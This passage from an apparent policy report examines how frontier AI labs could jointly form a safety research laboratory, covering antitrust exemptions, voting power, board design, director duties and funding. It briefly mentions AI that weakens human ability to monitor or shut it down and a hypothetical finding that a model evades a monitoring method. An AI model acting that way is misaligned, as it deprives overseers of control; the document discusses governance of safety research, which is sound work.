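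In the third version, each lab signs its own contract with an outside auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails. One lab's failure can still stop another lab's product, so the arrangement may work much like a direct agreement. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could at least give the labs an argument for the rule of reason. A jointly owned laboratory would be a convenient auditor, but it would be harder to call independent if the labs' employees controlled its board.

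In the fourth version, a law or regulation requires the pause, and labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Without such a law, the body's safest course is to give its results to all the labs, and to the public where possible, and let each lab decide what to do. It should not ask them for promises. Some labs will then probably release their models anyway, which is the problem a coordinated pause is meant to solve.

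### Rules that do depend on the form

Before completing a large acquisition, companies must file with the Justice Department and the FTC and usually wait 30 days. This rule can also apply to the creation of a new company. If three labs each paid $200 million for a third of the voting shares in a new research corporation, each purchase would exceed the filing threshold, which is a little over $130 million in 2026, so all three would normally have to file.

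If the labs formed an LLC instead, only an owner with a right to at least half of its profits, or half of its assets on closure, would have to file. If there were three equal owners, none would have to. The rules also exempt the formation of most tax-exempt nonprofits, including 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(6) bodies. Avoiding a filing saves time and paperwork, but that shouldn't decide the choice of form. A month's wait is short for a body meant to last for years, and the agencies can challenge a harmful venture whether or not it had to file.

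The second rule, section 8 of the Clayton Act, prohibits a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, with exceptions for firms whose competing sales are small. The rule is unlikely to affect a body that does only research, since an Anthropic executive and a Google executive may sit together on its board if it competes with neither company. But if the body began selling a monitoring tool that Google also sold, Google's executive might have to give up one of the two positions. Forming the body as an LLC would not reliably avoid the rule, because the agencies have argued that it applies to LLCs too.

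Government involvement matters more than the choice between a company and a nonprofit. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. A state could therefore charter a safety body and protect even an agreement among labs to delay a model, but its officials would have to review the body's decisions and be able to reject them. Few states have people who can judge whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The exemption also covers only American antitrust law, so it would not protect the labs in Europe.

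The president can offer similar protection through a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the route Thomas suggests for a standards body. Companies that follow such an agreement have a special defence against antitrust claims, as Felstead notes. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and government officials supervise the companies' meetings. This could suit an urgent programme, such as one on models that help to make weapons. It would be less dependable for a long-term laboratory, because the agreements expire after a few years unless the government renews them.

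### The missing guidelines

Until 2024 firms could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a restraint that was reasonably necessary for a beneficial joint project. They would also presume a project lawful if it fell within a "safety zone". A project normally qualified if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, and joint research qualified if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

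The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. A laboratory owned by most of the leading labs would probably not have qualified for either safety zone anyway, but firms lost the agencies' general assurance that useful cooperation between competitors was acceptable. The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement, and RAND, the Mercatus Center and others urged them to include AI safety.

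A Justice Department business review is the closest existing substitute for a waiver. Firms describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The answer doesn't bind the department later or stop private plaintiffs from suing. According to Just Security, a review often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. But the founders of a joint laboratory would spend months on contracts anyway and could request a review at the same time. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

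Labs do seem to be holding back from cooperation. When Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance in June 2026, the most pressing subject was distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Just Security, Meserole also testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Some of this caution may come from rivalry, since a lab that doesn't want to share information can cite legal risk as the reason. But the labs were cautious even about discussing a common attack, which is among the least harmful kinds of cooperation between competitors, so their legal fears appear to be at least partly real.

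### The 2026 bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption for AI safety work on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
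- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access to AI that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to address these risks. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so the bill could cover most of what labs would contribute to a shared laboratory. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model, but would have to notify the Justice Department in writing first. The bill applies to any two or more non-federal entities, so like the NCRPA it doesn't favour a particular corporate form.

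The labs would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, although the bill allows an insubstantial part of an action to have another purpose. The exclusive-purpose requirement could cause trouble for researchers, because a method that makes a model easier to control often also makes it more useful to customers. A lab that received information would also need internal controls on using it for other purposes. The exemption for sharing would not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

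An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the government more power to protect competition. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June as an addition to a larger House bill. It required notice of a delay to both the attorney general and the FTC, and either could ask a court to stop companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill drops the FTC. If the labs prove good faith and a proper purpose, the attorney general can stop them only by showing that their actions are likely to increase the AI risks overall, and showing harm to customers would not be enough.

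The bill also sets no waiting period after the notice, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure. Labs could notify the Justice Department of a delay and begin it the same day, without their customers learning that they had agreed to it.

The House sent its version of the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, the last step listed in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (FastDemocracy, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The labs disagree about how much they need an exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

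### Could a safety exemption shelter collusion?

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of colluding to slow the adoption of pollution controls under cover of a joint research programme on exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls, and the department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing the equipment. Such an agreement would have meant that no company had to fear a rival offering a cleaner car first. The companies settled that year without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. AI labs would face a similar temptation if their shared laboratory invented an expensive safeguard, since all of them would save money by agreeing that it was not ready.

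Officials and critics of the labs suspect other motives too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

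Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, argue in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely because the labs would bear the burden of proof. That burden is a real safeguard, but it applies only once someone sues, and a secret notice makes a private lawsuit less likely.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Just Security objects that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In 2014 the agencies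 issued reassuring guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress still passed an exemption for such sharing the next year.

Felstead surveys reforms ranging from agency guidance to legislation. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, or invite the labs to request a business review. Congress could exempt the sharing of safety information, as it did for information about cyberattacks. It could also amend the NCRPA to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. Felstead favours reform but expects courts applying the rule of reason to uphold most safety cooperation even if the law doesn't change.

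A shared laboratory could therefore start under existing law, with an NCRPA notice and a business review. If Congress also wants to let labs delay models together, it could reduce the risk of collusion by making each delay expire after a few months and requiring the labs to publish their reasons, except for details that would help an attacker.

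## How should ownership, votes and board seats be divided?

Antitrust law leaves the founders of a shared laboratory fairly free to choose how they divide control. The division matters most when the laboratory finds something that one of its owners would rather keep quiet. If its scientists showed that Claude could evade a widely used monitoring method, for example, Anthropic's power to delay publication would depend on its share of the votes, the majority needed for a delay, and the duties of the directors it had appointed.

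### What does a share carry?

A share in a company usually carries a vote and a claim on any surplus. The founders of a research company can add a right to use its results, and can allocate all three separately. Anthropic separated the financial claim from the vote when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google 13.4%, but that none of those shares has a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, which a company they organised holds for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put the co-founders' company's projected share of the votes at 50.1%.

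A safety research body will rarely have a surplus, so each lab's claim on the surplus matters mainly if the owners sell or close the body. They could limit each lab's claim to what it paid in, so that no lab profits from selling to the highest bidder. Votes and access to results matter much more, and they can be allocated separately. A small lab might have few votes but receive every safety method as soon as it works, because the other labs also gain when its models are safer.

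An association has no shares, so its bylaws have to attach votes and rights to classes of membership. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, groups its member firms by size. Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) elect three governors, mid-size firms elect one, and large firms (500 or more) elect three. A safety association could let labs that paid at least $50 million a year elect three directors and let smaller developers elect one. Universities might form a third class that received the results but had no vote. The Frontier Model Forum uses the simplest structure, a single class in which each of six firms appoints a director.

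### Equal shares or shares in proportion to payment?

If the founders hold equal shares, as Bellcore's seven owners did, they don't have to argue about what each contribution is worth. But if the labs also pay equally, none can pay more than the poorest can afford. Suppose four labs could afford $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million a year. Equal payments of $10 million would raise $40 million, whereas the labs would raise $100 million if each paid what it could.

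The labs could pay different amounts and still hold equal votes, as SEMATECH's members did. The largest lab would then pay four times as much as the smallest for the same vote. It might accept this if it wanted the smaller labs' models and knowledge more than it wanted control.

Allocating votes in proportion to payment gives a rich lab more reason to contribute, but the joint laboratory needs more than money. Access to a small lab's unreleased model could be worth more to the scientists than another $10 million from Google, and a lab that the others can always outvote will be careful about what it lends. A cap on votes, like the limit on how many Comsat directors AT&T could help to elect, would let the richest lab pay more without running the joint laboratory.

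### Does a larger share bring more power?

A lab's share of the votes can differ considerably from its power to decide outcomes. The most familiar measure of that power is the Banzhaf index. Lionel Penrose created it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to the textbook section *Calculating Power*. Each owner's count is the number of groups that have enough votes to win but would lose if that owner left. The owner's index is its count divided by the sum of all owners' counts.

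Suppose labs A, B, C and D hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes. The table lists every group of labs that can pass a decision needing more than 50% of the votes, and shows which groups can also pass one needing at least 75%.

| Group | Combined votes | Decisive members when more than 50% is needed | Decisive members when 75% is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | A, B | Group loses |
| A, C | 60% | A, C | Group loses |
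| A, B, C | 90% | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 70% | A, C | Group loses |
| B, C, D | 60% | B, C, D | Group loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | Nobody | A, B |
| **Total marks** | | **A 5, B 3, C 3, D 1** | **A 3, B 3, C 1, D 1** |

With a simple majority, A has 5 of the 12 marks, or 42% of the power. B and C have 25% each, and D has 8%. B has paid 50% more than C but has no more power, because replacing B with C in any group would not change the result.

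When a decision needs 75% of the votes, A and B each have 37.5% of the voting power, and C and D each have 12.5%. No group can win without both A and B, so each holds a veto. With shareholdings unchanged, the higher threshold halves C's power and raises B's by half.

The exact wording of the threshold can also determine whether each lab has a veto. If the four labs held 25% each, any three could pass a decision that needed "at least 75%", but a decision that needed "more than 75%" would take all four.

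*Voting Power*, a scholarly survey, describes several rival measures. One of them, the Shapley-Shubik index, is calculated by adding the owners to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each owner's votes give the group enough to win. It gives the same figures as Banzhaf for a simple majority, but when 75% is required it gives A and B 42% each and C and D 8% each. Neither index takes account of what the owners want. Real labs share investors and suppliers, so some of these groups are much more likely to form than others.

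### What if some labs have invested in others?

Investments already link five of the Forum's six members. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, and bought shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon. Amazon has since paid the full amount and holds roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia, a chipmaker outside the Forum, has also backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

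Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it its own reason to protect the company, though they don't let it tell Anthropic how to vote on a joint board. At the offering price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. A safety finding that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost the two investors about $3 billion between them, far more than the laboratory's yearly budget. Google's interests are mixed, since the same finding might send customers to its own model, Gemini.

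Anthropic might also hesitate to vote against its investors because it depends on them commercially. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of conflicts of interest with these partners and says it may not be able to anticipate or reduce them fully.

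A stable alliance can change the labs' power without changing their votes. In the four-lab example, suppose B owns a large part of C and the two always vote together, with 50% of the votes between them. When a decision needs more than 50%, the winning groups are the pair with A, the pair with D, and all four labs. The pair is decisive in all three groups, while A and D are each decisive in one. B and C's combined power rises from 50% to 60%, and nothing can pass without them. A's power falls from 42% to 20%, the same as D's, although A still has four times as many votes.

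The members could disclose their stakes in one another and recuse themselves from decisions about labs they had invested in, but this would exclude many directors. If the Forum's board had to decide whether to publish a paper about Claude, the directors from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all leave, and the decision would fall to OpenAI and Meta, two of Anthropic's competitors. In the plan for a supervised AI standards body, Thomas cites such voting blocs as one reason for an independent majority on the board.

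### Who should sit on the board?

Giving each firm a seat is the easiest design to agree on, because no founder has to trust another to represent it. It works less well as the membership grows or when the founders add independent directors. If independent directors outnumbered the labs' directors by two, the board would have 14 members with six labs and 22 with ten.

Thomas would have the member firms elect the industry's governors together. If six labs elected three governors, five independents would be enough for the same margin, on a board of eight. A governor who needs votes from several firms also has less reason to push for a rule that suits only one. Thomas accepts that the founders may insist on their own seats at first, but would have the law require elections once membership passes a set number.

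Even with elections, five linked firms could vote for the same candidates, fill every industry seat and leave the sixth firm with none. Reserving seats for particular classes of member, as FINRA does, gives smaller or unconnected firms some protection.

Thomas also uses FINRA as the example of an independent majority. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a broker, to outnumber industry governors. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and FINRA has given the same figures. But FINRA's current list shows 11 public governors, 10 from industry, and the chief executive. Not counting the chief executive, the public governors have a majority of one, and the board's current chair comes from the industry.

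In Thomas's scheme, a new independent governor would need support from both sides:

1. A nominating committee, most of whose members are independent, proposes a candidate.
2. The industry governors and the sitting independent governors vote separately, and the candidate needs a majority of each group.
3. The supervising agency may veto the candidate but does not have to confirm anyone.

Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Someone else would have to choose the first independent governors, since there would be no sitting independents to vote for them. Thomas suggests that the founding law either name them or set up a committee to choose them, with members from industry, the agency, civil society and politics.

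A private research laboratory would have no supervising agency, but its founders could copy most of this arrangement in the bylaws and perhaps give the veto to a scientific academy. The double vote would encourage the labs to respect the independent directors, but it could also favour candidates who never annoy the labs. With six lab directors, any three could block a candidate who had criticised their employers. The bylaws could reduce this danger by letting the independent directors fill a seat alone after the labs had rejected two candidates.

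Outsiders may not understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would address this by appointing eminent computer scientists. Thomas thinks governors need to be fluent in AI but needn't be eminent in the field, because staff would draft the rules and governors would mainly need judgement, political skill and a willingness to confront the companies. That is a good answer for a standards body, but a laboratory's board has to choose between research programmes, and MCC's experience suggests that weak oversight can lead to research nobody uses. Some of the independent members should therefore be working scientists, and the board should have technical advisers whom the labs don't choose.

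Outside experts often have ties to the industry they are meant to oversee. In 2017 PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, examined 13 current and recent public governors of FINRA and found apparent conflicts of interest among six, according to Waddell (2017). One was a joint head of the world's largest hedge fund. PIABA complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors joined after long careers in the securities industry, and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors. PIABA's members earn their living from disputes with brokers, so they had a motive to look hard for conflicts. Still, the joint laboratory would have the same difficulty, because many of the people who can judge an experiment on an unreleased model have worked for a frontier lab and may still own its shares. The laboratory could require its independent directors to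 sell those shares and take no consulting fees from the labs.

An independent majority would also depart sharply from normal practice in joint ventures. *JV Directors Duty of Loyalty*, by the consultants McGovern, Branding and colleagues (2019), reports that only about 22% of the ventures in their firm's database have even one director who works for none of the owners. Owners who pay for a venture generally want to run it, so the labs would probably accept an independent majority only if they kept some of the largest decisions for themselves.

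### Whom do the directors serve?

A Google employee who sits on the laboratory's board has two loyalties, but Delaware law generally recognises only the duty to the laboratory as a whole when that person acts as a director. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes a similar rule for English joint ventures, whose directors must promote the company's success for all its members.

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, applied this rule in *Guilbeau v. Footprint* in April 2026. A group of preferred stockholders had the right to choose a director, who voted with the rest of the board to reduce and finally remove their special rights. The stockholders argued that their director had an implied obligation to protect them. The court disagreed, stating that Delaware "does not generally recognize constituency directors" (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Fiduciary Duties*). OpenAI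 could therefore appoint a director to a joint corporation and have no legal complaint if that director voted to publish a paper about GPT.

A second case from the same court, *Zync v. Porsche*, shows the legal risk for owners who try to direct their appointees. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) summarises the allegations. A Porsche investment company placed one of its employees on Zync's three-member board. He refused to act on urgently needed financing without his employer's approval, and the deals fell through because of the delay. He also demanded confidential information about his employer's competitors and passed it on. Zync ran out of money and closed. In May 2026 the court let Zync's claims against the director and the investor go ahead, including a claim that the investor knowingly helped him breach his duty. It has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

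The same conduct could easily occur in a safety research body. A director employed by one AI lab might request the results of experiments on a rival's model and pass them to their employer, or stall a project until a manager there approved it. Mayer Brown points out that deliberate inaction can breach the duty of loyalty just as a vote can.

Directors may still talk to the owners who chose them. In *DSM Holdco v. Demoulas*, a chief executive argued that the outside directors who had removed him were loyal to his sisters, who had appointed them. After a trial, the court found that the directors had considered the sisters' concerns but made their own decision in good faith.

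Even an ordinary purchase can create a conflict of interest, as it would for a director who was also a Google executive if the laboratory wanted to rent computers from Google. Delaware law generally protects such a deal if a majority of the directors without a conflict approve it, if the disinterested stockholders approve it, or if its terms are fair. The safest course for the executive is to stay out of both the negotiation and the vote.

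The owners of an LLC can waive these duties, and they often do. McGovern and colleagues studied 50 joint venture agreements and found that about two-thirds of the LLC agreements waived the duty of loyalty completely. Across all 50, 34% waived it and 52% did not mention it, which normally leaves the default duties in force. None of the ventures outside the United States had a complete waiver.

Waiving the directors' duty to the safety laboratory would protect them from lawsuits, but it would also leave them free to suppress a result for their employers. The founders should keep the duty and specify in writing which information directors may share with their employers.

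### Which decisions should the owners keep?

A reserved matter is a decision that the board can't take without the consent of named owners or a large majority of them. Owners usually reserve changes to the founding agreement, the sale of the company and the admission of new owners. Owners are mostly free to vote in their own interest, so the law firm Honigman advises giving vetoes to them instead of to their directors. Mayer Brown gives similar advice but warns that an owner who used a veto purely to harm the company might still be liable.

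This arrangement protects the directors, but each item on the list also moves a decision from them to the labs, which have no duty to serve the joint laboratory as the directors do. McGovern and colleagues caution that a long list weakens the board. That would be particularly damaging here, because an independent majority has little power if the labs have reserved every important decision.

**The budget** belongs on the list, since no lab will agree to payments that the other owners can raise without limit. The owners could approve a total for several years by a 75% vote and let the board divide it among projects. The agreement should also specify what happens if the owners can't agree on a total. If the previous year's budget continues by default, a lab with a veto can block an increase but can't force a cut.

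**Admitting new members** is harder. If a fifth lab joined the four-lab example by buying newly issued shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, the original owners would hold 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. B, with 24%, would lose its veto over decisions that need 75%, because the other labs would together have 76% of the votes. If admission also needs 75%, B can refuse the newcomer merely to keep its veto. The founders could avoid this by setting the entry conditions and price in advance and letting the independent directors decide whether an applicant meets them.

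**Publication** should stay off the list as far as possible. A 75% rule would let A or B suppress a paper about its own model. Excluding A from votes on papers about A doesn't work well if the others still vote by shares. B would hold 30 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so C and D could not outvote it, and B could veto papers about its largest competitor. If the owners must vote, the three uninvolved labs should have one vote each.

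A better arrangement would give the labs a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to identify their trade secrets and any details that would help an attacker. Someone independent of the labs would decide which of these to remove, and the head of the research body would publish the rest. The labs could reasonably demand the right to appeal to the independent directors, who might allow a longer delay while a lab fixed a dangerous flaw.

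### How can the owners break a deadlock?

Ties can easily occur. Four labs with equal shares can split two against two, and in the weighted example, A and D together have as many votes as B and C. On a board, the simplest remedy is an independent chair with a casting vote, though the labs will then disagree more over who to appoint.

Deadlocks among the owners are harder to break, because reserved matters are meant to be decided by the owners and not by an outsider. Joint venture agreements commonly send such disputes first to the parents' chief executives, who can trade a concession in the laboratory for one elsewhere. This can help settle a budget dispute, but a chief executive has even more reason than a director to suppress an embarrassing paper. The next step may be mediation or arbitration. An arbitrator can decide whether an owner has delivered the computing time it promised, but has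 no good way to decide whether the laboratory should study deception or biological weapons next.

If the owners disagree about research, they could let any group of them pay for a project the others don't want, provided that everyone receives the safety results. This resembles MCC's separate programmes without the exclusive licences. It would work for most experiments, but not for one that needs an unwilling lab's model.

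As a last resort, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian for a corporation whose deadlock threatens serious harm. Many joint ventures also have a buy-sell clause, under which one owner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. In a venture with two owners, this encourages a fair price, unless the first owner knows that the second can't raise the money. The clause would suit a safety laboratory badly, because a quarrel would end with one frontier lab in control of the scientists, the computers and everything the laboratory had learned about its competitors' models. The owners would do better to agree in advance that, if a deadlock is permanent, the research goes to a university or another nonprofit and each lab gets its confidential material back.

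## How can members be bound to pay?

Votes and board seats determine who directs a shared laboratory's money, but someone still has to provide it, and each member lab would prefer that the others did.

### Free riding in numbers

Suppose four labs each gain 40 cents from every dollar anyone spends on shared safety research. A lab that spends a dollar alone gets 40 cents back and loses 60. If all four spend a dollar, each receives $1.60 and comes out 60 cents ahead.

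| Labs that pay $1 | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 |
| 3 | +$0.20 | +$1.20 |
| 4 | +$0.60 | |

A lab is 60 cents better off if it keeps its dollar, whatever the others do. If four labs each reason this way, they will fund nothing, although all would gain if they all paid.

Three paying labs still gain when the fourth stays out, so the founders could sign an agreement that takes effect once three labs have joined. The third lab would then gain 20 cents by signing instead of nothing, although it would gain more if another lab signed in its place. If the agreement needs all four signatures, no lab can benefit by staying out, but any lab can block the project or demand special terms.

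The example leaves out a good deal. Labs do not all benefit equally, and a lab that gained more than a dollar from each dollar it spent would fund the research alone. Labs also deal with each other year after year, so one that shirks may find its rivals less helpful later. Most of the people who benefit from safer models own no part of any lab, and the 40 cents does not include their benefit. A free rider may also get less than the payers do. Webre (1990), in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, points out that firms often have to repeat a piece of research before they can understand and use it.

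A lab might also pay its dollar and then spend less on its own safety work. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, their study of SEMATECH, describe a member's useful research with this equation:

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

RE is the member's "effective" research, RI is what it spends on its own research, and RS is the total that all members pay to the consortium. The government adds λ dollars for each dollar that members pay, and θ is the value to this member of a dollar of shared research relative to a dollar of its own. If θ is 0.4, the government adds nothing and four members pay $1 each, the last term is $1.60, as in the example. But a lab that already did all the research it wanted could cut its own spending by $1.60, so its total spending, including the $1 it paid, would fall by 60 cents.

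Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former SEMATECH members how membership had affected their research spending, and five replied. Three said their dues came out of an unchanged research budget, and two said membership had let them spend less. A duty to pay the shared laboratory therefore doesn't guarantee more safety research overall, though the same money may buy better research.

### Dues and payments by programme

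The simplest way to bind members to pay is through flat dues, where an association sends every member the same bill. If a member doesn't pay, the association can suspend its vote, expel it, or sue for money the member has already promised. Flat dues work for a budget like the Frontier Model Forum's $3 million, but a laboratory that needed $300 million could not ask a small developer and Google for the same amount.

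Some associations charge by size instead. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers, set its dues by revenue band, with separate bands for firms selling up to $5 million, $25 million and $100 million a year (SEMI 2019). A firm has to disclose only which band it is in, but its dues jump when its revenue crosses into the next band.

A consortium that charges by programme, as MCC did, can instead enforce payment by withholding results from firms that don't pay. SEMATECH charged for its whole agenda but at first also relied on exclusion, licensing its knowledge only to members for two years and giving them first use of new equipment. Irwin and Klenow argue that if a consortium exists to make firms fund research that also benefits outsiders, it needs such privileges, as well as a subsidy, to keep its members.

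A safety laboratory should share its safety methods even with labs that haven't paid, but it could withhold other benefits, such as votes, seats on the committee that chooses projects, time on the shared computers, and places for visiting staff. A lab that hadn't paid would receive, for example, a new test for deception but no help from the laboratory's engineers to run it.

### Capital calls on owners

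The owners of a company can agree to capital calls, which are demands for more money, usually in proportion to their shares. Suppose four labs have each put in $100 million and own 25%. The company calls for another $50 million from each, and only lab D refuses. Under simple dilution, D has contributed $100 million of $550 million, so its share falls to 18.2%. If the agreement counts the new money double as a penalty, D's share falls to $100 million ÷ $700 million, or 14.3%. Olshan's *Capital Call Defaults* (2026), a law firm's note on property companies, presents the choice between a penalty and simple dilution as the first thing to settle.

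The founders need to put the rule in writing. According to Bayard's *Failure to Make Capital Contribution Does Not Necessarily Result in Reduction of Interest* (2019), courts have enforced dilution clauses, but if an LLC agreement has no such clause, an owner that ignores a capital call may keep its whole share. Each lab that paid would then have put in $150 million for the same 25% share as D.

Even with a clause, dilution is a weak threat in a company that will never pay a dividend, because D saves $50 million and loses only some votes. Dilution might deter D more if decisions on reserved matters needed over 75% of the votes, because D would lose its veto once its share fell below 25%.

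Delaware law permits harsher terms. Under *Section 18-502*, as published by LegalFix, an LLC agreement can rank a defaulting owner's interest behind the others', force its sale, or cancel it. The other owners may also lend the missing money. This explicit permission is valuable because courts often refuse to enforce a penalty in an ordinary contract that is out of proportion to the loss. But a lab that had lost its whole stake would have little reason to keep lending the company its models, so the founders might do better to suspend a defaulting lab's votes until it pays.

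The agreement should also specify whether the company can sue for the money. In a New York court case about a Delaware LLC, the plaintiffs argued that dilution could not be the only remedy because the agreement didn't call it exclusive. To avoid that argument, the labs could write that an unpaid call is a debt with interest, and that dilution applies in addition to the debt.

Creditors can sometimes enforce a member's promise to contribute too. A Delaware court opinion concerns a man who lent money to a friend's company. The company was supposed to repay him from a co-founder's capital contribution, which the co-founder never made. After four years he sued both of them, relying partly on a section of the LLC statute that lets a creditor enforce an owner's obligation to contribute. A firm that leased computers to the safety company might use the same section against a lab that had promised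 money, but not to collect money that the company could choose to call for and hadn't yet called. A fixed payment schedule is therefore better security for a long lease than a general power to call for more money.

### A levy on sales

The table applies SEMATECH's levy (1% of sales, with a floor of $1 million and a cap of $15 million) to four hypothetical AI labs. The last column shows what each lab would pay if they instead agreed on a $300 million budget and split it in proportion to sales, with no lab paying more than 40%.

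| Lab's yearly sales | 1% with no cap | 1% with SEMATECH's floor and cap | Capped payment as a share of sales | $300 million budget, 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $600 million | $15 million | 0.025% | $120 million |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $15 million | 0.038% | $120 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $15 million | 0.15% | $57.1 million |
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $5 million | 1% | $2.9 million |
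| **Total** | **$1.105 billion** | **$50 million** | | **$300 million** |

The cap cuts the money raised by more than 95%. It also makes the smallest lab pay a share of its sales 40 times as large as the largest lab's. Irwin and Klenow report that critics attacked SEMATECH's schedule for the same kind of unfairness. SEMATECH's cap took effect only at sales above $1.5 billion, and three of the four hypothetical labs have sales far above that. Adjusting the cap for inflation since 1987 would raise it to a little over $40 million, but it would still bring in little more than $130 million.

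A cap limits the richest lab's influence. Without one, the lab with $60 billion in sales would provide 54% of the budget, and the laboratory's scientists would know that half of them could lose their jobs if that lab left, however few votes it had. Under SEMATECH's terms it would provide 30%. The 40% limit is a compromise that raises six times as much as SEMATECH's cap and charges the smallest lab less. SEMATECH could set its limit at 15% because it had 14 members, but four labs paying at most 15% each would cover only 60% of any budget.

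The labs would also have to define sales. Anthropic sells little except AI, but Google puts Gemini into its search engine and office software, and nobody can say exactly how much of that revenue comes from the model. Google would have a reason to choose a low figure. Rivals should not see one another's sales figures, so each lab could report its sales to an outside accountant, who would apply an agreed definition and tell the research body only what each lab owed.

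A levy on sales makes the budget rise and fall with the market. If AI revenue dropped by a third, the research body would have a third less to spend unless it kept a reserve or the members had agreed to a minimum contribution. Fixing the budget and dividing it among members in proportion to their sales avoids this, but a member whose sales hold up must then pay more when its competitors' sales fall.

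### A levy on computing providers

Thomas proposes funding a supervised industry body through a charge on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. If that spending were $300 billion a year, a charge of between 0.05% and 0.1% would raise $150 million to $300 million a year.

A levy on large computing providers would make almost everyone who uses AI on American infrastructure contribute, including firms that run foreign or open-weight models. It would also weaken any lab's power to threaten the budget, because no lab would fund the body directly. Enforcement would be comparatively easy, since there are far fewer of these providers than AI developers and the government could collect the levy like a tax.

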